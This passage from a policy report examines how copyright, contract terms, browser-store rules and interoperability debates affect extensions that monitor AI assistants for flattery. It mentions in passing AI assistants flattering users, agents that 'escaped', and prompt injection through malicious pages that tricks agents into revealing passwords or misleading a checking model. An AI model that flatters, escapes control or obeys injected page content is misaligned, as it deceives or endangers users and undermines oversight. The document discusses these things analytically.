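Hiding an ad has the best legal support. Section 230 describes restricting access to material the user doesn't want, and German competition law allows ad blocking. The legal risk grows when a filter removes more than ads. In 2016 a faulty entry in a filter list made Adblock Plus hide editorial items on one of Springer's sites, and Springer asked the courts to forbid hiding editorial content as well as ads. A monitor that hid whole replies flagged as manipulative would wrongly hide content far more often, given the error rates of current detectors.

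A warning leaves the reply in place, so a court might decide that it doesn't restrict access to anything and that Section 230 doesn't apply. The maker would then have to defend the warning as its own speech, and the wording could matter. In a later Enigma ruling, from 2023, the Ninth Circuit held that calling a rival's program "malicious" or a "threat" was a statement of fact, which Enigma could challenge as false advertising, while "potentially unwanted program" was an opinion. False advertising claims are mainly available to businesses harmed commercially by an advertiser's statements, but the distinction between fact and opinion also matters in defamation law. "This reply may be flattering you" is therefore safer than "ChatGPT is lying", and also more accurate, given how often monitors are wrong.

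In Germany, Safety Nudges' label might raise the same copyright question as an ad blocker, because adding it changes the page. A developer could avoid the question by showing warnings in the browser's side panel, which leaves the provider's page untouched, but users might be less likely to notice them there.

Rewriting a reply has the weakest protection under Section 230, because the tool supplies new words instead of only blocking old ones. Copyright may be less of a problem. The Ninth Circuit held in *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992) that a device that temporarily altered how a game played did not create an unlawful new version of it. In Germany, changing a reply's text might be safer than blocking one of the page's scripts, since the text is closer to the variables in Sony's games than to the page's program. The more serious problem is that a user could mistake the monitor's sentence for ChatGPT's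 and rely on it. OpenAI could then object that the tool had put false words under OpenAI's name. A monitor that shows its correction beside the original avoids most of this risk and lets the user judge which version is right.

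## The written rules and conduct of AI companies and extension stores

A provider or browser maker can also act against a monitor without going to court, by enforcing its own terms of service or store rules. These rules show what the companies could do. Some evidence of how they would act comes from 2026, when Anthropic and Google both cut off outside tools that paying customers were using.

### Four contracts

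Ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot accept different contracts. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the US version of Google's general terms (2026), which took effect on 30 July, and Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025).

| Company | Automated access or extraction | Reverse engineering | Protective measures | Exception for outside research |
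|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No automatic or programmatic extraction of data or output | No attempts to discover the underlying components of its systems | No bypassing of rate limits, restrictions or safety measures | None |
| Anthropic | No scraping, and no automated access without an API key or explicit permission | Banned | No bypassing of its systems or protective measures | None |
| Google | No automated access that violates machine-readable instructions on its pages | No extraction of trade secrets or other proprietary information | No bypassing, jailbreaking or adversarial prompting | Only within Google's own testing programmes |
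| Microsoft | No bots or scrapers | No clause in the Copilot terms, but a general Microsoft agreement also applies | No technical attacks, jailbreaking or "prompt-based manipulation" | None |

Google comes closest to an exception for research. It allows jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its limits) and adversarial prompting only "as part of our safety and bug testing programs". Google runs those programmes and chooses what they cover. Anthropic can permit automated access in individual cases. In practice, an outsider who wants to test either company's assistant in these ways has to ask the company first.

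Google's and Microsoft's terms also apply to people who aren't logged in. Meta lost its contract claim against Bright Data because its terms covered only the use of accounts, a gap that Google's and Microsoft's wording is meant to avoid. A court might still doubt that a visitor who never clicked "accept" had agreed to the terms.

### Whether a reader extracts output

OpenAI's ban on programmatic extraction is the clause most likely to apply to a monitor that reads conversations. Safety Nudges fits the ban's wording because it uses a program to copy each exchange from the page. Extensions that translate replies and screen readers that speak them aloud also fit it. OpenAI gives users ownership of the output, so read literally, its terms let people copy their own property by hand but not with software.

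A narrower reading is that OpenAI wants to stop bulk collection, especially by companies that would train a rival model on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI separately forbids that training. The narrower reading seems better because California law governs the contract for users outside Europe, and courts there usually interpret an unclear clause in a standard contract against the company that wrote it.

A user may never get to make that argument to a judge. OpenAI can close an account if it "determines" that the user broke the terms. Outside Europe, a user who loses the internal appeal normally has to go to arbitration, and OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or the fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* has the same ban on extraction, but it requires OpenAI to act "reasonably and objectively" when it suspends someone and lets the user go to a local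 court. A European who loses an account for using a reader therefore has a better chance of getting it back.

Google's clause is the easiest for a monitoring extension to satisfy. Machine-readable instructions, such as a robots.txt file, list the addresses that automated visitors should avoid, but an extension that reads a Gemini page the user has already opened isn't visiting any address itself. Google also doesn't claim ownership of what Gemini writes for a user, so its separate warning against scraping other people's content is a poor fit for such an extension.

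Microsoft's wording is much broader. The company tells users not to use "tools or computer programs (like bots or scrapers)" to access Copilot. A web browser is a computer program, so Microsoft can't mean this literally, but the vagueness leaves it a lot of discretion.

Anthropic bans scraping, but monitors could be affected more by its ban on using Claude in ways that it reasonably believes expose it to "reputational harms". A tester or record pool that published a report on Claude's flattery might damage Anthropic's reputation, though a private warning to one user hardly would. Read literally, the clause would also cover a hostile product review, and a court might refuse to enforce it that far. Judge Breyer's ruling against X suggests that a company can't easily recover money lost through published criticism, but Anthropic could close an account without claiming damages.

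Readers that reveal hidden data also come closer to violating the ban on discovering the components of OpenAI's system than readers that check only the visible text. Suganthan, for example, studied the data behind ChatGPT's page to learn how the system worked.

OpenAI also forbids users to "modify" its services. A monitor that adds a warning label under a reply arguably modifies the service on one person's screen, as does an ad blocker. OpenAI appears to tolerate ad blockers, but this gives only limited assurance that it will tolerate monitors, because under its terms, failing to enforce a clause doesn't waive the right to enforce it later.

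The penalty also differs between companies. Anthropic can close a Claude account, in which case the user would lose the assistant and perhaps some old conversations. Google can delete an entire Google Account, including its email and files, after a material or repeated breach. Microsoft may withdraw access to Copilot "and potentially all other Services" at its sole discretion and without notice. Someone who relies on Gmail or Outlook could therefore lose much more by monitoring Gemini or Copilot than by monitoring Claude, even if the chance of a ban is small.

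### Rules for testers and toolmakers

OpenAI and Anthropic both direct users to send automated questions through their APIs. OpenAI's business terms, which cover its API, forbid customers to extract data by any method other than the API. A program that also sends questions through the chat page, as Wang and colleagues' does, would normally need permission. A tester that follows the terms would therefore miss the differences that Wang and colleagues found between the API and the chat page.

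Some companies also restrict testing through official channels. Google Cloud (2026) forbids customers to test its services "in order to find limitations or vulnerabilities" unless their agreement expressly permits it. Finding limitations is the purpose of testing an assistant. Researchers regularly publish benchmark scores for Google's models, so Google doesn't seem to apply this rule to ordinary comparisons, but it could cite the rule against a tester it disliked. Microsoft similarly restricts performance testing of the APIs for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace product.

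OpenAI's business terms also create a problem for local readers. A detector that runs on a laptop has to be small, and developers often train small detectors on examples that a larger model wrote or labelled. OpenAI lets API customers use its models' output to build classifiers, but not to distribute those classifiers to others, and the maker of a local reader has to distribute the detector to users. The maker could avoid the restriction by getting training examples from people or from a model that anyone can download.

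Anthropic forbids outside developers to collect or store the passwords or session tokens that give access to a Claude account. A session token keeps a browser logged in, and anyone who has it can usually act as the user. The rule excludes a remote reader whose server logs in to fetch a user's history, a design that also carries a high risk under the CFAA. The rule doesn't affect Safety Nudges' method of copying text from a page the user has opened.

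### What Chrome's store requires

Most readers also have to satisfy Google as the owner of Chrome's extension store. In January 2026, Google's *Program Policies* already required each extension to have a single, narrow purpose. An extension could send user data to another company only if necessary for that purpose or for a few reasons such as security. The policies also forbade selling user data to brokers.

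Walton (2026) announced stricter rules for Google on 1 July, and Google began enforcing them on 1 August. Three of the changes affect monitors:

1. An extension may collect only data that is "strictly necessary" for the single purpose it has disclosed to users.
2. The developer must prominently disclose all data collection, even when it is closely related to the extension's purpose, and must tell existing users if the handling of their data changes.
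3. Google bans extensions designed to circumvent "safety guardrails, usage restrictions, or other protective measures" of AI services.

The privacy changes include a duty to notify existing users, which would cover a case like Urban VPN Proxy's, where the extension began copying chats after an automatic update. But Google's rules already forbade sales to data brokers while extensions were harvesting chats, so a written rule protects users only if Google checks what extensions do.

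A local reader can easily meet the data rules because it doesn't need to send chat text anywhere. The developer of a remote reader has to justify everything it sends. The makers of Safety Nudges could reasonably argue that a checker needs some earlier conversation as context. Keeping the conversations afterwards to improve the detector would be harder to defend. The January rules let developers use data to improve an extension's single purpose, but improvement may not count as "strictly necessary" now.

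The rules also make it difficult to combine designs in one extension. If a reader that warns about flattery also offered to donate the user's chats to a research pool, Google could treat donation as a second purpose and require a separate extension, because the warnings don't depend on it. An extension that discloses donation as its only purpose, as Ad Observer did, fits the rules better. Its makers would still need each donor's explicit consent before anyone read specific chats, because Google restricts human access to user data.

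Two older, less conspicuous rules could also cause trouble for monitors. Google doesn't allow extensions with broken features, so a redesign of ChatGPT's page that breaks a monitor could also put it in breach of the store's rules. Extensions also may not imitate warnings from the browser or operating system, which limits how a monitor can present its own warnings.

### What counts as circumvention

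The ban on circumventing AI services' protective measures is the hardest of the new rules to interpret. CyberInsider points out that Google gave no examples. The obvious targets are extensions that insert jailbreaks into a chat or help people exceed a message limit. A monitor that reads a reply and comments on it does neither.

The uncertainty comes from the phrase "usage restrictions". Android Authority takes it to mean limits such as a cap on messages, but it could also mean the restrictions in a provider's terms of service. In that case, OpenAI's ban on programmatic extraction would in effect become a rule of Chrome's store, and Google could remove a reader extension for breaking a contract between OpenAI and its users.

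The wording favours the narrower meaning. Google refers to measures "implemented by" AI services, which describes a technical barrier better than a sentence in a contract. It also refers to extensions "designed to" circumvent, so a tool that accidentally conflicts with a restriction should be safe. A monitor would be in more danger if it disguised itself after ChatGPT began checking for extensions, or if it unscrambled text that OpenAI had deliberately made unreadable to programs. Google decides which reading applies, and developers have little leverage over that decision if it removes their extension.

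The Chrome store pages for at least two monitors, LiveScope and Monitor your AI, were still online in November 2026, more than three months after enforcement of the rules began. The two had seven users between them, so reviewers may never have noticed them.

### Firefox, Edge and Safari

Other browsers offer partial alternatives. Firefox normally runs only extensions that Mozilla has signed, but developers can distribute signed extensions from other websites. Mozilla also defended Ad Observer when Facebook opposed it.

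Edge can install extensions from both Microsoft's own store and Chrome's store. A monitor that Google removed could therefore still reach Edge users if Microsoft accepted it.

Apple's rules could be the most restrictive for monitors. Safari extensions come inside apps, and Apple's App Review Guidelines have for years required an app that uses another company's service to have permission under that service's terms. Applied strictly, this rule could keep a ChatGPT monitor out of the App Store if OpenAI's terms did not permit it. Apple's rule explicitly depends on the provider's terms, while it is unclear whether Google's new rule does.

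### The four designs under each rule

The table rates how naturally the wording of each rule covers each design. The ratings don't predict whether a company would enforce a rule. Chrome's rules apply to testers and record pools only if they use an extension.

| Rule | Local reader | Remote reader | Tester | Record pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on automated access or extraction | Arguable | Arguable | Clear breach on most chat pages; the API is the permitted route | Low risk if donors use the provider's own export; otherwise arguable |
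| Bans on reverse engineering | Low risk for visible text, higher for hidden data | Low risk for visible text, higher for hidden data | High risk if it tries to extract hidden instructions | Low risk |
| Bans on bypassing protective measures | Low risk unless it hides from detection | Low risk unless it hides from detection | High risk if it evades rate limits or bot checks | Low risk |
| Anthropic's clause on reputational harm | Low risk | Low risk | Possible breach if it publishes | Possible breach if it publishes |
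| Chrome's limit on data collection | Easy to meet | Must justify all the text it sends | Easy to meet if it sends only its own questions and the answers | Donation must be the disclosed purpose |
| Chrome's limit on people reading user data | Not relevant | Needs consent if staff read chats | Hardly relevant | Needs explicit consent |
| Chrome's ban on circumventing AI safeguards | Low risk on the narrow reading | Low risk on the narrow reading | High risk if it exceeds limits | Low risk on the narrow reading |

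A local reader that shows only visible text has the fewest problems, and it was also the safest design under the CFAA. But it only arguably complies with OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, and Microsoft's terms are vague enough to cover almost any tool.

### How Anthropic treated outside clients

A company's written rules don't show how often it will enforce them. The best recent evidence comes from disputes over clients, the programs through which people send work to a model. This evidence is only indirect for monitors, because these clients were alternatives to the providers' own software and didn't check the assistant for the user.

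Anthropic sells access to Claude mainly through flat monthly subscriptions, such as the Max plan at $200 in January 2026, and through its API, where customers pay for each piece of text the model processes. Subscribers can use Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. OpenCode, an open-source alternative, also let them use their Claude subscription. According to VentureBeat, the user logged in with a Claude account, and OpenCode then sent requests to Anthropic with headers (short labels attached to each request) that identified it as Claude Code.

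In January Anthropic started to detect and reject such requests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the main reason was technical instability. He said outside clients caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and users blamed Claude when those clients failed. Developers suspected the reason was money. One estimated that a month of heavy use under a subscription could easily have cost more than $1,000 through the API.

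Both reasons are plausible, and both could be true. Anthropic's filters also banned some users by mistake. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the company lifted all the bans it knew of and invited the makers of outside tools to get in touch, but kept the block.

In April Anthropic stopped letting customers use their subscriptions for outside agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run programs and open files on a user's computer. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), customers could still use Claude in those tools if they paid through the API or a new pay-as-you-go option. In May the company partly reversed this decision. VentureBeat reported that all paid subscribers would receive a separate credit to spend on outside agents. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* describes angry replies from customers, some of whom said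 they were switching to OpenAI's Codex.

In a 15 June update to *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused the planned separate credit and that outside apps would still draw on ordinary subscription limits. In October it added monthly API credits to some plans without changing that arrangement.

The June update implies that outside apps may use a subscription, but Anthropic's compliance page for Claude Code, as it stood in November 2026, forbids outside developers to route requests through their users' subscription plans. Anthropic also reserves the right to enforce this without notice. A small company would find it hard to plan a product around such uncertain permission.

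Anthropic has also cut companies' access to Claude. In June 2025, it withdrew most of its direct capacity from Windsurf, a programming tool, with less than a week's notice. In August, it revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. VentureBeat, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI had used Claude to benchmark its own models and test safety responses, which is close to what a tester does. But Anthropic also complained that OpenAI's staff were using its programming tools, and it told Wired that it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The case shows that Anthropic will cut off a competitor, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent tester.

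### Google's suspensions and OpenAI's opposite choice

Google acted more abruptly. In February 2026 it suspended people who had used OpenClaw with their subscriptions to Antigravity, its programming tool. Some were paying $250 a month. Varun Mohan, who ran Antigravity, said that a huge increase in "malicious usage" had made the service worse for everyone else, but he accepted that some users hadn't known they were breaking the rules. VentureBeat noted that OpenClaw's creator had joined OpenAI about a week earlier, so Google was also cutting off a tool with ties to a rival. A shortage of capacity would be enough to explain the suspensions, though the timing suggests that rivalry may also have played a part.

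Users reported receiving no warning. In *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users*, a post on Google's developer forum, one paying customer asked why Google hadn't published a list of permitted clients before banning anyone. Some users claimed to have lost their whole Google Account, but Google said it had cut off only Antigravity. PiunikaWeb (2026) found a user who was told by email that the account had been disabled for a policy violation, with no mention of OpenClaw.

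On 27 February Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. It kept the ban, named OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code as prohibited, and recommended API keys instead. In its current terms, Google promises advance notice where reasonably possible, except when notice would compromise the operation or security of its services. A company that believes its servers are overloaded could easily invoke that exception.

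After Anthropic's block in January, OpenAI instead worked with OpenCode so that people could use their ChatGPT subscriptions there. It later made a version of this arrangement official. According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, people can let certain partners' tools use part of their ChatGPT plan's allowance. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, includes a section on such connections.

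This openness helps OpenAI commercially by attracting customers whom Anthropic has annoyed. But OpenAI launched with a small set of partners, including Notion and GitLab, and other developers have to fill in a form to express interest. Sharing an allowance also doesn't give the partner access to the user's conversations or memory, which protects privacy but leaves a monitor with nothing to check.

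The arrangement could still help with a remote reader's costs. If OpenAI accepted the reader's maker as a partner, the user's ChatGPT plan could pay for the model that analyses each reply. The reader could use that allowance to check Claude, which OpenAI would have little reason to oppose. If the reader used it to check ChatGPT, OpenAI would supply both the assistant and the model checking it, and could end the arrangement at any time.

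### How far this evidence applies to monitors

The disputed clients used large amounts of computing power that the subscription price didn't cover. A reader doesn't add this cost, so the strongest reason for the 2026 restrictions doesn't apply to it. Testers are more like the banned clients because they send automated questions, but a small tester costs far less to serve than a programming agent that runs all night.

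These cases mainly show what providers can do. Anthropic could distinguish its own client from an imitation, and Google could identify accounts whose traffic came mainly from outside tools. Both could act on many accounts within days. A monitor that only copies text from a page sends the provider no such traffic, so it is harder to detect from the server. The page can still check for some extensions, though.

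Both companies also partly backed down after complaints from customers, who paid up to $250 a month and could move to a competitor. Few monitors have enough users to create similar pressure. OpenCode could replace Claude with one of OpenAI's models, but a monitor of Claude cannot substitute another assistant. Its users could leave Claude, but they would have to care more about the monitor than about the assistant.

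### Google as provider and store owner

Google can set restrictions on the use of Gemini and enforce them against extensions through Chrome's store. OpenAI and Anthropic don't control that store, so they would have to ask Google to act against an extension. They could, for example, allege copyright infringement, since Google promises to respond to clear notices of it. Admiral similarly used a copyright complaint to get its domain removed from EasyList.

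Google's interests depend on which assistant a monitor checks. A tool that detects ChatGPT flattering people doesn't harm Google and may even help Gemini, but detecting the same behavior in Gemini could embarrass the company. Many monitors cover several assistants, as LiveScope does with five. If Google removed such an extension over how it assessed Gemini, users would lose its checks on the others too. The maker could publish a separate extension for Gemini, but Google might reject it because it forbids developers to submit several extensions with duplicate functions.

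There is some evidence that Google doesn't always use its store to protect its other businesses. It still distributes ad blockers, which threaten its advertising revenue. It also gave Urban VPN Proxy a "Featured" badge. This looks more like a failure of review than deliberate tolerance, but a company using its store to shield Gemini would probably have reviewed the extension more carefully.

But removing popular ad blockers would have caused an outcry, whereas Google could remove a small monitor with almost no one noticing. Microsoft has the same two roles with Edge and Copilot. Apple's position is slightly different. It controls Safari and the App Store and offers ChatGPT through its own software, so it has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, which a monitor might criticise.

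## The debate over connecting to a platform without its consent

Facebook, Amazon and Anthropic have insisted that outside tools need their permission to work with their services. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction author and activist, disagrees. In a series of 2019 essays for EFF, he defends adversarial interoperability, which means connecting a new product to an existing one without the permission of the company that makes it. His examples include ad blockers, unofficial printer ink and independent phone repair. A user-side monitor that a provider hasn't approved fits the definition too.

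### Doctorow's history of the computer industry

Doctorow argues that such connections repeatedly kept dominant companies from shutting out their rivals. In the 1980s, computers from other makers could not reliably run software written for IBM's personal computer, partly because of a chip that held IBM's code. According to *IBM PC Compatible*, one of the EFF essays, the company Phoenix had one programmer write a full description of what the chip did. Phoenix then worked with a second programmer to turn the description into new code. It sold the resulting chip to IBM's rivals, and dozens of manufacturers entered the market.

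In 1993 Andrew Tridgell, an Australian doctoral student, released Samba, free software that let other computers share files and printers with Windows machines. Doctorow recounts in *SAMBA versus SMB*, also written for EFF, that Tridgell worked out Microsoft's proprietary protocol by recording traffic on a local network. When Microsoft changed the protocol, programmers who used Samba on their own networks updated the software to match.

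Apple did something similar with iWork, its 2005 office suite, which could open and save most Microsoft Office files. Microsoft's updates sometimes broke this compatibility, and Apple paid engineers to repair it. In Doctorow's account for EFF, Microsoft's own customers came to depend on exchanging files with Apple users and complained when an update interfered.

Doctorow argues that today's largest companies grew through such connections and now use the law to prevent them. In Knight Foundation's *Fix the Internet, Not Big Tech*, he recalls that Facebook, in its early years, gave bots to people who had left MySpace so they could keep in touch with friends who had stayed. Facebook later sued Power Ventures for trying the same thing on Facebook. He wants lawmakers to reform the CFAA, section 1201 and patent law so that companies can no longer use them to block such connections.

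The history is less conclusive than he suggests. He mostly cites successes, and failed attempts are less likely to be recorded. IBM had also published exhaustive technical documentation, which made Phoenix's work easier. More importantly, customers owned their IBM computers and ran Microsoft's programs on their own machines, so neither company could change them all overnight, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT's page for everyone in an afternoon. Facebook's MySpace bots did work against a live service, but they are only one example.

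### Whether the threat alone is enough

Doctorow also claims that a tool can protect people who never install it. In a 2024 podcast for EFF, he imagines a meeting where someone proposes making ads 20% more invasive to raise revenue per user by 2%. A colleague warns that 20% of users would then look up how to block ads, and the company would never earn anything from them again. Total revenue would fall by about 18%, to 0.8 × 1.02 = 0.816 of its old level.

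More generally, suppose a change raises revenue per remaining user by a fraction g and costs the company a fraction b of its users. The change pays only if:

(1 + g)(1 − b) > 1

With a gain of 2%, the company loses money once about 2% of users start blocking.

Doctorow's best evidence for this kind of pressure is the pop-up ad. Ethan Zuckerman, who later sued Meta over Unfollow Everything 2.0, invented it at the web company Tripod. In his EFF article *Adblocking: How About Nah?*, Doctorow writes that after browser makers began to block pop-ups by default, advertisers stopped asking for ads that hardly anyone would see.

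Ad tracking is a less encouraging case. By Doctorow's figures, 26% of internet users were blocking ads in 2019, yet publishers still carried ads that tracked people. He blames the power of advertisers in a concentrated market. The threat of blocking therefore seems to work better when blocking is on by default for most people, and monitors are far from that. Gruber (2026) quotes a passage in which Doctorow still describes ad blocking as a way to bargain with companies.

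### Middleware

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and his colleagues Barak Richman and Ashish Goel make a related case based on democracy instead of competition. Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology* quotes their comparison of the large platforms' power to a loaded weapon on a table. They argue that a democracy shouldn't rely on the people sitting nearby not to pick it up.

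One proposal is middleware, independent services between a platform and its users that rank, label or filter what each user sees. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Keller (2021) suggests that a user might add a trusted news organisation's fact checks to Google News, or choose a version of Facebook that Disney had made suitable for children. Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, supports the idea but doubts that anyone has solved its practical problems.

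Fukuyama responded to Keller and other critics by narrowing the proposal. In his reply (2021), also titled *The Future of Platform Power*, he concludes that only a light version is politically feasible. The platform would continue the expensive work of removing pornography and incitement, and middleware would add labels. He compares this to NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rates the credibility of news sources. Safety Nudges does much the same for an assistant's replies, so the light version of middleware is close to a user-side monitor.

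### What the critics fear

Keller's hardest question is whether a user should be able to give a middleware company access to other people's data. A user can let the company read her own posts, but her feed may also contain breastfeeding photos that a cousin shared with a few friends. A law that lets the company see those photos permits the kind of transfer that led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. If the company can't see them, as Fukuyama prefers, it misses much of the content it is supposed to organise. Keller suggests that on Facebook it could miss content from more than 80% of users, though she warns that good data are scarce.

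The obvious remedies also have problems. Asking every friend for consent would flood people with requests, and letting Facebook vet the middleware companies would put it in charge of its own competitors. EFF wants new rules that open up platforms and guarantee users control over their data. Protecting privacy by law is better than leaving it to Facebook, but users can't retrieve leaked photos by suing.

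Security is a problem even when the outside company is honest, because each connection gives attackers another way in. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) argue that AI agents should connect services whether or not the owners cooperate. They concede that a malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords or doing things its user never wanted.

The main economic objection to connecting without consent is free riding. A company that runs a service has to recover its costs, so a rival that uses its servers without paying can charge less, and the next company has less reason to build anything. Microsoft kept developing Office after Apple learned to read its files, so some free riding is compatible with investment. But Microsoft paid nothing when Apple's software opened an Office file, whereas every request to a live service uses its owner's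 computers. Marro and Torr accept this objection and want agents to respect a platform's charges and limits. That is a large concession, since a platform can set its charges high enough to keep outsiders away.

Each side also pays engineers to undo the other's work. Marro and Torr think AI has made this much cheaper for the outsider. They report that agents' success rate on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything a person can do on a page, so a company gains little by making its pages hard for programs to use.

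An agent could repair a monitor's code soon after a platform redesign, but platforms can respond with more aggressive defences. Cloudflare, which protects websites, already sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense.

### Beeper Mini's week in December 2023

Beeper Mini shows how quickly a determined platform can wear down a small developer. The app let Android users use iMessage, Apple's messaging service for its own devices, and was meant to cost $2 a month. Beeper had reverse engineered iMessage to connect to it.

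Beeper Mini stopped working on Friday 8 December. Beeper first cited server problems, according to Android Authority's *Apple confirms it took down Beeper Mini to 'protect its users'* (2023). The next day, Apple said it had blocked techniques that used fake credentials to get into iMessage (Gurman, *Apple says it shut down the Beeper Mini app*, 2023). *Apple Blocks Beeper Mini* quotes a longer extract from Apple's statement, in which the company warned of spam, phishing and the exposure of metadata (information about messages other than their content).

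Beeper got the app working again, but only for people who signed in with an Apple ID, because registering a phone number no longer worked. The company put off charging until it could restore that feature, so the app earned nothing, according to Android Central's *Beeper Mini is down for some after Apple vowed to protect iMessage*. By 13 December users were again not receiving messages, according to Android Authority's *Beeper continues to fight Apple's relentless attempts to block its iMessage service* (2023). A day later Beeper posted that it would understand if users uninstalled the app. Tom's Guide's *Beeper Mini goes down again for some* reproduces the post.

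Beeper answered Apple's security argument by saying that its app offered people encrypted chats. Both companies could have been right, because the app might have made its own users' messages safer while its method of connecting gave spammers an opportunity.

Apple imposed these blocks on its own systems without needing a court order, so the legal reforms that Doctorow wants would not have prevented them. Within a week Beeper had lost its revenue, its easiest sign-up method and its reliability. A tester is just as vulnerable to blocking, but a reader is harder to block because it works in a browser where the user has already logged in and needs no credentials of its own. Beeper Mini also let people who hadn't bought an Apple device use servers that Apple paid for, so Apple had a stronger free-riding complaint than a provider would have against a reader.

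### When the tool checks a service instead of competing with it

Doctorow says companies use section 1201 against critics, such as researchers who look for security flaws, as well as against competitors. EFF's list of examples includes Tracking Exposed, a group that used data from volunteers to study how platforms recommend content. Still, most of Doctorow's reasoning is about helping people leave a dominant service, and a monitor doesn't do that. Nor do ChatGPT's users need one to stay in touch with friends who use another assistant. A monitor could help competition indirectly by showing people which assistant flatters them least.

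Several objections to connecting without consent are weaker for a monitor. A monitor doesn't take customers, so free riding matters less, and Keller's problem with the cousin's photos seldom arises in a chat with one human participant. Security depends on the monitor's design. A malicious page quoted by the assistant could mislead the model that checks the reply, but a monitor that can only show warnings can't spend the user's money. A monitor that reads the conversation remotely still creates another copy that someone could steal.

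The case for connecting without permission is stronger for critics than for rivals, because a rival can pay for a licence and still compete, while a critic who needs the platform's approval has a reason to be gentle. When OpenAI let outsiders investigate its escaped agents, it limited them to seven agreed questions.

A monitor may damage a provider's reputation more than a rival product would. The provider has a fair complaint if a published finding is wrong, which is a real possibility given the error rates of current detectors. If the finding is right, the damage comes from the provider's conduct, and avoiding that damage is a poor reason to block the monitor.

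Reputation also matters for Doctorow's claim about threats. Suppose a provider makes its assistant more flattering and earns 2% more per user. It loses nothing when people install a monitor unless they stop using the assistant. If 0.1% of users had a monitor and all of them left, the provider would still earn 1.9% more than before. Private warnings to a few people therefore put little pressure on a provider.

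A published report can reach the other 99.9% of users, so testers and record pools have more influence than their size suggests. That reach also gives providers more reason to shut them down, which is how Edelson explained Facebook's treatment of Ad Observer.

### A freedom to connect or a duty to admit

Doctorow's legal reforms would create a freedom to connect, so a company could no longer use the reformed laws to punish an outsider for connecting to its service. *Amazon v. Perplexity* already gives readers some of this freedom under the CFAA, though not under contract law. A duty to admit would instead require the company to provide a means of access, such as an API open to qualifying tools. Several laws already impose such a duty on particular industries.

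A freedom to connect does not make the connection reliable, because the provider may still redesign its page or refuse a connection, as Apple did. The tool's maker then has to keep up. The freedom also does not require a provider to reveal a model's name or the searches behind an answer. And because nobody decides who may connect, it helps dishonest tools like Urban VPN as much as honest monitors, unless privacy law stops the dishonest ones.

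Requiring providers to admit monitors can give monitors stable access and force providers to disclose data they would otherwise withhold. But it also makes monitors less independent. The provider builds and runs the access point, so a tool that relies on it receives only the data the provider supplies. Whoever decides which tools qualify can also exclude unwelcome critics.

Some people object that unauthorised connections only delay the real solution, a legal duty. Marro and Torr reply that legislation is slow and that dominant companies may strengthen their positions in the meantime. Voluntary access is not a safe substitute, since platforms can withdraw it. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) describes how large social networks closed their public APIs, which made it hard to build outside tools for organising feeds.

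Doctorow wants both required interfaces and the freedom to connect without a platform's permission. On his website, Craphound (2019), he warns that if a law opened only certain parts of Facebook, companies would treat everything else as off limits and sue anyone who touched it. EFF accordingly calls required interfaces a "floor" that would achieve only half the goal. In his newsletter, Pluralistic, Doctorow describes standards as the carrot and unauthorised connection as the stick. If OpenAI let an official API for monitors deteriorate, the monitors' makers could go back to reading the page. This fallback works for visible text, but for hidden data a regulator would have to enforce the duty to provide an interface.

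Neither approach funds the tools. Keller recalls the Internet Content Rating Association, which in the early 2000s invited trusted groups to publish lists of websites that users could block or allow. None did, because the work was hard and thankless and offered no way to make money.

The social network Bluesky is a more recent test. Since 2023 it has let outsiders create feeds for its users, who now number more than 45 million. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them and two developers of feed-building tools. Outsiders have built far more for Bluesky than anyone has built to monitor AI assistants, so letting outsiders connect clearly helps. But the work depends on unpaid hobbyists, and several complained that Bluesky does little to help users find their feeds. Bluesky's own feed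 has also benefited from detailed data on what people click and view, some of which the company has begun to share.

One of the two developers runs a tool that hosts thousands of feeds. About 150 sponsors used to cover most of its server costs, and Bluesky once contributed $1,000. After use surged around the US elections, donations no longer covered the bill.

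## Laws that already oblige companies to let outside tools in

Laws in a few industries already require companies to give outsiders access. In the European Union, banks must open customers' accounts to licensed apps, and the largest online services must open some of their data to researchers. These laws show how companies behave when they have to cooperate. The strictest part of the law on online services will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

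### From borrowed passwords to licensed access

Early budgeting apps asked for the customer's online banking password. The app's server logged in as the customer and copied balances and transactions from the page, a method called screen scraping that needed no help from the bank. But a password that lets an app read an account may also let it move money, and the bank could not easily tell the app from a thief. A remote reader whose server logged in to the user's ChatGPT account would raise the same problem.

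Banks had commercial as well as security reasons to object. German banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter their PINs on outside payment sites, until the country's competition authority found in 2016 that the ban unlawfully restricted competition. The privacy concern had some basis. Plaid, an American company that connects apps to banks, agreed to pay $58 million to settle claims that it had collected more data than the apps needed, though it denied wrongdoing.

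The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in January 2018, replaced borrowed passwords with a formal procedure:

1. The app's maker registers with a national financial regulator and takes out liability insurance.
2. The customer picks a bank in the app, which usually sends the customer to the bank's own login page. The app never needs to see the password.
3. The bank gives the app a digital key that works only for the access the customer approved.
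4. The app fetches the data through the bank's API whenever the customer asks, and up to four times a day otherwise.
5. The customer confirms the permission again after 180 days.

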